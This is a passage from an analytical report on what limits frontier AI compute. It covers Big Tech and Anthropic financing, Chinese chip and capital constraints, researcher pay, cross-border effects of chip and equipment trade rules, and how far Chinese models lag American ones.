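The four companies have paid for most of their expansion out of their own earnings, but they have little left over. Their combined free cash flow (what remains after running costs and capital expenditure) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Another $300 billion of spending in 2027 would have to come mostly from higher earnings, lenders or shareholders.

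Investors are growing wary. In October, Google's parent, Alphabet, lost $500 billion of its market value in a day, and Amazon's shares fell by about 7 per cent, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Slower growth in Google's search business was part of the reason. The rating agency Moody's has warned that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

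But investors' doubts have not yet reduced spending. Microsoft did cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft therefore had money and customers but not enough finished capacity.

### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

A shortage of money should affect the frontier labs before the cloud companies, because the labs earn much less. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025 the company announced a $50 billion programme of data centres and chips, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced almost $50 billion of debt that lenders have since committed to it.

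The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for this purpose borrows the money in three classes of debt, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so there is always hardware to sell if Anthropic stops paying.

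| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom supplies the chips but doesn't lend any money. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and it must then cover what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

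The data centres have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and provide the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, the debt carries 7.75 per cent interest despite Google's support, probably because the lenders also bear the risk of construction delays.

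An interest rate of 8.5 per cent is high for a large company but far from prohibitive. The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. If they would lose everything in a default, that premium would cover their average extra losses at a 2.5 per cent chance of default each year. If they expected to recover half their money, it would cover those losses at a 5 per cent chance. Lenders usually also want compensation for bearing risk, so they probably thought default was less likely than that.

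Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the 2.75-point gap, because the A2 lenders also get their money back before the B lenders. If the A2 lenders would have accepted 7 per cent without the guarantee, for example, the guarantee would be worth 1.25 points and earlier repayment the other 1.5. The full 2.75 points is therefore an upper bound, so the guarantee saves at most $660 million a year in interest on $24 billion of debt.

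That bound applies only to the price of the loan. Lenders provided just 13 per cent of the money without Broadcom's support, and nobody knows whether they would have lent the other $30 billion at 8.5 per cent, or at all. This matters for larger projects, because Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 GW for frontier labs through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt and with the same share guaranteed, that would require up to $690 billion of debt, of which $600 billion would be guaranteed. A slump in demand for AI that stopped Anthropic from paying would also weaken its guarantors, Broadcom and Google, because they depend on that demand too.

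Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing power, and later figures for Anthropic support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus for its public share sale, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its cash would cover more than three years of spending at that rate.

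But if this spending kept growing fourfold a year, the cash would last only about 15 months without revenue. Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power. The September draft of its prospectus put the figure at $518 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The $800 billion equals 20 years of spending at the current rate, but less than two and a half years if spending keeps quadrupling every year. Anthropic can probably afford these commitments only if its revenue also grows very fast. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz expects it to recover.

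### When capital could become the limit

A sponsored article on The Information's website calls capital the primary bottleneck for AI, ahead of computing power. The three cloud executives it quotes are more moderate. Charles Fisher of Lambda calls the difficulty "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build and customers arrive much faster. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave says capital markets will always finance a project that has contracts with investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider safe.

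Nebius, another cloud company, could borrow against Meta's credit because Meta agreed to buy any computing power that Nebius did not sell to others. Many companies have no such customer. A company like Nebius without one would pay more to borrow or fail to raise the money. Capital can therefore limit a small cloud company even when American AI as a whole has plenty.

Over a longer period, national income limits how far spending can grow. Analysts expect the cloud companies' capital spending to level off after 2027, according to Vanguard. The table compares their forecast with what would happen if spending kept growing at its recent rate of about 70 per cent a year. It assumes that American gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation.

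| Year | Analysts' forecast | Share of US GDP | At 70% growth | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | 2% | $0.8 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 3% | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 3% | $2.2 trillion | 6% |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 3% | $3.8 trillion | 10% |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 3% | $6.5 trillion | 17% |

The trend in AI investment cannot continue to 2030 without a much larger economy. Americans invest roughly a fifth of GDP in total, including houses and factories, and AI would need most of that. American GDP is only a rough comparison because the cloud companies also earn and build abroad, but foreign savings would only briefly delay the limit. If AI raised output enough, the economy could support much more investment.

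The analysts' forecast is probably too low. The four companies raised their guidance for 2026 by about 14 per cent between January and October, from just over $640 billion. But if the analysts are right, a lack of money will slow AI well before 2030. With flat spending, the computing power that companies buy each year would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, by 30 to 49 per cent a year instead of the recent 150 per cent. If chip production followed the trend that would strain American electricity supplies in 2030, that year's new data centres would cost nearly $3 trillion, more than twice the analysts' forecast. Whether investors will pay for them depends mainly on revenue. The latest annualised revenues in Epoch AI's study, $47 billion for Anthropic in May and $25 billion for OpenAI in February, add up to less than a tenth of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026.

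### Chinese companies can't spend all their money on chips

China's largest technology companies spend much less. In the third quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 60 per cent from a year earlier, and Tencent's was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times the figure a year earlier (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not publish accounts, but it reportedly planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026 (Malik, 2025, *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*). If ByteDance spread that spending evenly over the year, the three companies together spent about an eighth as much as the four American ones in the third quarter.

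Even this is a lot of money compared with the supply of Chinese chips. Alibaba and Tencent spent about $38 billion in the second and third quarters combined. At the estimated $20,000 price of a 950DT, Huawei's whole 2026 output of 1.5 million chips would cost $30 billion. The comparison is rough, because the two companies also pay for buildings, ordinary processors, other makers' chips and deposits on later deliveries. But they could probably afford most of Huawei's output by themselves.

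The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips provides a better test, since it reduced the supply of chips without changing how much money the companies had. Days later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its goal of more than 20 GW of data centres by 2032 and reduce its capital expenditure, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. If money had been Alibaba's only limit, losing access to some chips would not have made it consider spending less. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said its next model would take longer to train. Both companies were more confident about running finished models, for which Chinese chips are good enough.

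Money is nevertheless becoming tighter. 虎嗅's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), a commentary on the second-quarter results, notes that free cash flow turned negative at both Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba's was still negative in the third quarter, at minus 34.5 billion yuan, and the company does not expect it to turn positive until late 2028, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. But investors are still willing to pay, and in August they bought HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares that Alibaba sold to finance AI. Tencent expects its cash payments to stay near their peak through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*.

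The Chinese state adds less money than people often assume. Its third chip fund has about $47 billion to invest over several years, not much more than Alibaba and Tencent spent in six months, and it finances factories instead of data centres. Provincial subsidies and state bank loans add to this, but their total is hard to establish.

Chinese start-ups are in a weaker position, probably limited by both money and chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). 虎嗅 reports that DeepSeek's first step after raising money was to build a large data centre, which is how a company short of money would behave.

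### What researchers' pay measures

Pay for AI researchers seems to be the clearest sign of a shortage of skilled people. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that a university postdoc earns about $50,000 a year, many researchers at frontier labs earn around $1 million, and a few stars earn over $30 million. Meta has allegedly offered OpenAI researchers packages worth $100 million.

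Epoch AI explains these differences with economist Sherwin Rosen's superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a large market and several weaker people cannot replace a stronger one. AI research meets both conditions. A better training method improves a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and several weaker researchers cannot replace a stronger one because a lab has computing power for only a limited number of large experiments. Suppose a lab can run ten at a time, and a very good researcher learns something useful from two of them while a star does from three. Hiring more very good researchers adds little if they would learn from the same two.

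Good judgement is worth more at a lab with more computing power. As a rough calculation, a researcher who makes OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget 0.1 per cent more productive is worth $50 million a year to the company. The same person at a lab with a $500 million computing budget would be worth $500,000. *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers 100M* points out that salaries are most of a typical software start-up's budget but a small fraction of a frontier lab's, so a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips can easily afford to pay its few researchers very well.

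Star researchers' high pay is therefore evidence that good judgement is scarce relative to computing power, but not that labs lack researchers in general. If they did, they could speed up progress by hiring many more at ordinary salaries. But researchers must compete for computing power, and most of the labs' spending on it goes to experiments. Labs also pay highly for reasons other than ability, since a new employee may know the results of a rival's expensive experiments. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* finds that superstar pay is concentrated in large firms with a lot of computing power, as the scarcity of good judgement would imply.

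### The supply of researchers

Chinese companies pay researchers much less than American ones do. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the difference is about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. If a shortage of researchers were the main limit on Chinese AI, companies with billions to spend would probably have bid salaries up further.

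*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers vacancies at six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba. The companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American labs. Part of the gap comes from counting vacancies for new graduates as requiring no experience. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. Almost a fifth of the engineering vacancies were for students and recent graduates.

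These low requirements could mean that Chinese universities produce many capable graduates, or that experienced people are too hard to find. Another reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that the government presses universities and employers to recruit on campus. The study counts vacancies, not applicants, so it cannot measure a shortage. It does show one way scarce chips increase demand for people. ByteDance wanted engineers who could get more out of Nvidia's chips, and for another post it favoured candidates who also knew Huawei's and Cambricon's chips. A company with enough Nvidia chips would need fewer people for that work.

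On Maimai, a Chinese networking site for professionals, AI vacancies rose more than tenfold and applications elevenfold between January and July 2025, according to Jiemian's *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles*. Specialists were still scarce, with five jobs in search algorithms for every two candidates. Caixin's *China’s AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) reported an overall surplus of applicants that December. Demand has since risen sharply, with AI jobs making up 26.2 per cent of vacancies at Chinese technology companies in early 2026, up from 2.3 per cent a year before, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026). Some of that increase may come from employers adding "AI" to the titles of existing jobs.

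The United States depends heavily on people who trained abroad. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those it placed in the top fifth, 47 per cent took their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. These figures are old and miss researchers whose employers no longer let them publish. But Epoch AI found in 2026 that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, probably partly because of the pay.

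Visa rules could reduce this flow. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers who are abroad, initially for a year. The H-1B is the main US work visa for skilled staff. The fee is less than four months' salary for a junior researcher at a frontier lab, so it would rarely prevent a hire there. Universities and small start-ups would find it much harder to afford. Tighter rules would therefore affect the labs slowly, by reducing the number of people who train at American universities.

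### AI systems that do research

A frontier lab can also replace some researchers with its own models, which turns a shortage of people into a shortage of chips. At the rental prices of late 2025 and early 2026, a junior researcher's salary of $350,000 would rent eight to ten Nvidia H200 chips for a year. If AI agents on those chips do more useful research than the junior researcher would, the lab gains by renting the chips instead. But the agents also need computing power for their experiments, and the chips they run on could otherwise serve customers.

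This substitution suits American labs better than Chinese ones. A junior salary at DeepSeek would pay for only two to six of the same chips, and Chinese companies have trouble getting them at any price. Epoch AI expects that labs with more computing power could use their best models to pull further ahead, even if their computing advantage stayed the same.

In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI was speeding up the labs' research, perhaps noticeably but not yet dramatically, and expected this to change within a few years. Models have improved a great deal since then. By October, Anthropic had made automated AI research central to its business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes the goal in its prospectus as "closing the loop" and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This shows where Anthropic intends to use its computing power, but not how much research its models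 already do.

Epoch AI expects automation to raise the pay of the best researchers, because someone with good judgement can direct many AI agents at once. Judgement would then be the last part of research labour to remain scarce, until models become better at that too.

### What this means for the United States and China

In the United States, neither money nor the number of researchers is likely to limit frontier AI through 2027. Money becomes a more likely limit from 2028, when spending growth at the current rate would take a rapidly rising share of national income. It could also become the limit sooner than any other resource, because investors can change their minds within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. If investors lost confidence, computing power would still grow for about a year as companies received the equipment they had already ordered. Forecasts for 2030 should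 include a case in which spending levels off at a little over $1 trillion a year.

In China, more money would currently do little for the largest companies, and more researchers would do little without computing power for their experiments. But money could become a limit soon after chips became plentiful. At the price of Huawei's better chips, computing power equal to a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would cost $92 billion, nearly as much as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance now spend in a year on everything. To buy much more than that, the three companies would need cheaper chips, higher revenue or state support. The country could afford the extra spending, since the companies now spend only about 0.5 per cent of Chinese GDP.

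## How does one country's shortage affect the others?

Chips, money and electrical equipment cross borders, so a shortage in one country can ease or worsen a shortage in another. Trade rules largely determine whether the first shortage lowers the world's total computing power or only changes where chips run.

### Ten million chips and two countries

Suppose factories make 10 million H100e in a year, and Country A has power for 6 million of them and Country B for 5 million. If chips move freely, A runs 6 million and B runs the other 4 million. A's power shortage changes where the chips run, but not how many run. If A bans exports to B, A can still run only 6 million. The other 4 million sit idle, or the chip designer foresees this and never orders them. A's power then limits how many chips run worldwide, even though B has power to spare.

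| Trade rule | Running in A | Running in B | Idle or never made | What would raise the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 6 million | 4 million | 0 | More chips |
| Only A's companies may use chips in B | 6 million | 4 million | 0 | More chips |
| Exports to B limited to 2 million | 6 million | 2 million | 2 million | More power in A, or a higher limit |
| No exports to B | 6 million | 0 | 4 million | More power in A, or an end to the ban |

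Separate forecasts for the two countries would also be wrong under free trade. A forecaster who looked only at power would expect 6 million chips to run in A and 5 million in B, which is 1 million more in total than the world makes.

If A instead has enough electricity for all 10 million chips, a ban leaves the world total at 10 million, and every chip A exports is one fewer for its own companies. Exports therefore reduce A's computing power when it is short of chips, but not when it is short of electricity.

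### What H200s for China cost American buyers

The United States was mainly short of chips in 2026, so exports to China could reduce the American supply. In January the government began reviewing applications for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Applicants must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for use in the United States. IFP estimated that the rule would allow exports of up to a million chips, and proposed a way for officials to check for diversion.

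Under IFP's method, making chips for China takes production away from American customers if three conditions hold. Chinese and American orders must share inputs, at least one of the shared inputs must be scarce, and the inputs would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers. IFP judged that new H200s very probably met all three. As evidence for the third, it noted that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, then stopped because it was waiting for Beijing to approve imports, and reportedly used the capacity to make Rubin chips for American customers instead.

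IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing stock would have the same effect. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, when most customers wanted newer chips.

The size of the loss depends on memory. An H200 has six stacks of HBM, while a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has eight of the same type. The memory in 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200, so American customers would lose about 1.7 units (0.75 × 2.3) of computing power for every unit China gained.

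This assumes the supply of this memory is fixed, so IFP calls its figures the maximum trade-off. The table shows what happens if only part of the memory comes from B200s and the rest from extra production or products other than AI chips.

| Share of the memory taken from B200s | B200s lost per 100,000 H200s | Computing power lost per unit China gains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| 59% | 44,000 | 1.0 |
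| 50% | 37,500 | 0.85 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

American customers lose more than China gains only if at least 59 per cent of the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s. That is likely over a few months, because memory makers agree volumes with customers 6 to 12 months ahead. Over a year or two, the makers can build more capacity or make less memory for phones and laptops, so the loss should shrink. The loss would also be smaller if packaging or logic limited B200 production and left some memory unused.

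Some of the lost B200s would have gone to other countries. If three-quarters would have gone to the United States, roughly its share of the world's AI computing power, its loss would be 1.3 units instead of 1.7. The immediate loss would be smaller still if some of the American B200s would have sat unused at first for lack of electricity.

Making a million new H200s for China would displace at most 750,000 B200s, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. That is about 5 per cent of the chips likely to be sold worldwide in 2026, but the H200s would increase the computing power inside China by more than half from its level at the end of 2025.

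### Idle chips in Hong Kong

Most of those chips have not reached mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to two unnamed people. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Hong Kong cannot power the licensed chips that have to stay there. The stored chips would need roughly 0.9 GW, less than 1 per cent of the effective capacity that mainland China expected to add in 2026.

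By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A large unused stock on one side of a border and sharply rising prices on the other are strong evidence that the limit on supply is a trade rule. Beijing set the rule in this case, but an American ban would leave the chips just as idle.

The stockpile estimate is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, that is about 89,000 H200s, so either most of the stockpile came from other quarters or the estimate is too high. According to both this article and Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026), Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and left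 them out of its sales forecast.

Chinese companies have looked for substitutes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. A forecast based only on the American licence rule would have overestimated how many H200s China would get and missed these cards.

### Chinese transformers and rare earths

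American data centres depend on China for some of the equipment that connects them to power. China supplies over half of American imports of battery storage systems and low-voltage transformers, according to *Power Surge* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. Techstrong.it reports that imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 by October 2025.

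Transformers change the voltage between power lines and users, and a site cannot connect to the grid without them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries are a major reason for delays to American data centres.

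On 26 August 2026 President Trump restricted this trade by signing an order that prohibits new purchases of certain foreign equipment for the high-voltage grid, including Chinese equipment. Reed Smith expects detailed rules 120 to 180 days after the order, between late December and late February (*Executive Order 14420 Restricts Foreign Equipment in the U.S. Bulk-Power System*). The government could also order utilities to replace equipment already in use, according to Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*.

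Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates that the supply of power transformers already fell 15 per cent short of demand in 2026. It predicts that data centres will be affected most, because they bought Chinese units to shorten their wait while utilities largely avoided them. It is still unclear how far the order covers data centres' own equipment. The order is meant to protect the grid, but if it covers that equipment fully, it will worsen the American power shortage.

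A shortage of rare earths could also slow the construction of power plants. Gas turbines need heat-resistant coatings that contain yttrium, a metal the United States gets largely from China. China exported 333 tons of yttrium to the United States in the eight months before it introduced export controls in April 2025, and 17 tons in the following eight months, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) connects this dependence to data centres' rush for gas turbines.

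So far there is little evidence that yttrium has limited turbine production. In late 2025 GE Vernova, one of the three large manufacturers, had enough yttrium to last into 2026 and was working with the government to build up stocks, according to *GE Vernova working with US government to boost stocks of yttrium*. While such stocks last, factory capacity is more likely to be the limit. If they ran out, yttrium's shadow price would jump, because the shortage would hold up turbines worth far more than the metal.

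China has paused some of its other controls. It extended its pause on the wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). But the licensing system remains in place (Center on Global Energy Policy, *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*). In June 2026 China also imposed export controls on two American rare-earth producers, which Gupta (2026) describes as central to American efforts to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths.

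The pauses are part of wider trade talks between the two governments, so forecasters should treat chip rules and mineral rules as linked. Tighter American chip controls could lead China to restrict minerals again, which would slow American power projects. A scenario with strict chip controls should therefore include a higher risk of power delays in the United States.

### The Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 affects AI through Gulf construction, Gulf money and energy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the war disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, making building materials harder to import, and that it may make engineers harder to attract. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September, six months after the attacks on its data centres.

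The direct loss of computing power should be small, because even the full 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus would have less than 2 per cent of the world's AI capacity in 2030 if chip sales follow their present trend. If the campus opens late, its chips can go to other countries that have power for them. Some investors also remain committed. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a June forum did not expect big companies to abandon the Gulf.

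Gulf investment abroad could matter more to other countries than the data centres built in the Gulf. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China. The war has added the cost of air defences and other protection at home. If the UAE had to reduce its foreign investment to pay for them, American projects would need other investors, but there is no sign of such a reduction yet.

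Higher energy prices alone would do little harm to data centres, because electricity is a small part of their costs. Interrupting fuel supplies to East Asia would be much worse, because it could stop the chip and memory factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Losing one month of world chip production at the 2026 rate would mean about 2.7 million fewer H100e, more than ten times what the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi can run.

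### American labs that build abroad

American companies can avoid some of the power shortage at home by building in other countries. OpenAI's partnership in the UAE is the clearest example, and longer delays at home might lead others to follow. In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second of ten countries as a place for a data centre, but another one-year delay would put it fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

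Foreign sites could make up for only a modest American shortfall. If the present trend continues, a 10% shortfall in the power American AI needs in 2030 would be 16 to 21 GW, or three to four times the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Part of that campus will serve the UAE's own government and businesses. To cover the shortfall, several countries would have to connect large sites quickly, and many have longer waits for connection than the United States.

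Chinese companies have fewer ways to use foreign data centres because American rules now restrict their access to rented chips. The United States can therefore use foreign data centres to relieve some of its power shortage more easily than China can use them to solve its chip shortage. This resembles the second row of the allocation table, where only A's companies may use chips in B. In that row, the world total is as high as under free trade, but A's companies control all of it.

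### Building a linked forecast

In a linked forecast that covers only chips and power,

*chips running in a country = min(chips made there + imports − exports, power / power per chip)*

National forecasts must record each exported chip as another country's import, so that they do not add up to more chips than the world makes. The same applies to memory, transformers, turbines and investment. They should also count rented computing power only once. Grid connections, land and permits cannot move between countries, so each country needs its own estimate of them.

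Trade rules limit flows on both sides of a border, as the H200s in Hong Kong show. A forecast also has to include how companies and governments respond, and how long each response takes. Nvidia moved capacity from H200s to Rubin chips within weeks, while a new transformer or turbine factory takes much longer to build. Governments can change a rule in a day, so running separate cases for strict and loose rules is better than averaging them.

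A linked forecast of the world total reduces to a single-constraint forecast if the scarce input can go wherever the other inputs are available. In the example, chips are the only limit under free trade because the two countries together have power for 11 million chips. If they had power for only 9 million, power would be the only limit. Any export limit of 4 million chips or more gives the same total as free trade, though the total does not show which companies get the chips.

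Each country can be forecast separately if no important input crosses borders, or if cross-border flows are already fixed and will not respond to shortages elsewhere. Separate forecasts can be a good approximation over a few months, because suppliers have already allocated most of their output. Over several years, they would work only if China, for example, made its own memory and chipmaking equipment and stopped renting chips abroad.

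## Why are Chinese models only months behind with so much less computing power?

China used about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the United States had at least half. Yet the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Some commentators conclude that a shortage of chips hardly matters, but that depends on how one measures the gap and on what Chinese developers use in place of chips.

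### How far behind China is

Evaluators usually measure the lag by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score and counting the months from then to the Chinese model's release. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Epoch AI's measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. It assumes that

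*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))*

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

The gap in months was smaller in early 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, were four months behind the closed frontier on average, or 8 ECI points. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so 8 points would normally take about seven months. American models must have gained them at nearly twice the usual pace, so a four-month gap in 2026 can mean as large a difference in ability as a seven-month gap did before.

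The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released in April. Digital Today (2026) reports that the evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas and placed the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did much better. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated Kimi K3's lag at about a month and a half on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and at four to five months on a preliminary ECI score. The ECI estimate is the better guide to general ability, because the Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic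 tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strongest.

| Measure | Models | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Open models, early 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |

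The most recent estimate in months is from DeepSeek's researchers, who in October put their own lag at roughly three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Later that month a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). A lag of four to six months is a reasonable estimate for the autumn of 2026, though American companies have released stronger models since.

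### Why benchmarks can make the gap look smaller

Many reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put it at 2.7 per cent in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. The gap can't have tripled between April and May, so these figures depend mostly on which test is used.

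Gaps between percentage scores also shrink as the scores approach 100. By the formula above, moving from 90 to 93 per cent on a benchmark takes more than three times as much extra capability as moving from 50 to 53. Two models can therefore have almost the same score on an easy test and differ greatly on hard problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes, found that the model also performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

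Developers choose which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, scaling01 counted 24 that tested vision or agentic tasks and none that tested long documents or security. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that all of the model's scores came from the maximum effort setting, at which it typically uses far more tokens than American models do in similar tests. He thinks the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

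Unreleased models hide part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company announced it only in April and released a related model to the public in June. Chinese labs also test models before release, so only the difference in delay affects the measured gap. scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing adds about a month. Forecasting when China will match the best American model already known to exist avoids some of this problem. By extending current trends, scaling01 forecasts that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

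Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that China has already caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He is right about some kinds of coding, but a country can match the frontier in coding and still be more than seven months behind in mathematics.

### What a tenfold disadvantage costs

A lag of several months is compatible with a large shortage of computing power. Suppose two labs know the same methods and differ only in how much computing power they have. If their computing power grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit three times as useful, their effective computing power grows 12-fold a year. The weaker lab is then behind by

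*lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(12)*

where R is the stronger lab's advantage in computing power and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Stronger lab's advantage | Lag (months) |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 |
| 4 times | 7 |
| 10 times | 11 |
| 20 times | 14 |
| 100 times | 22 |

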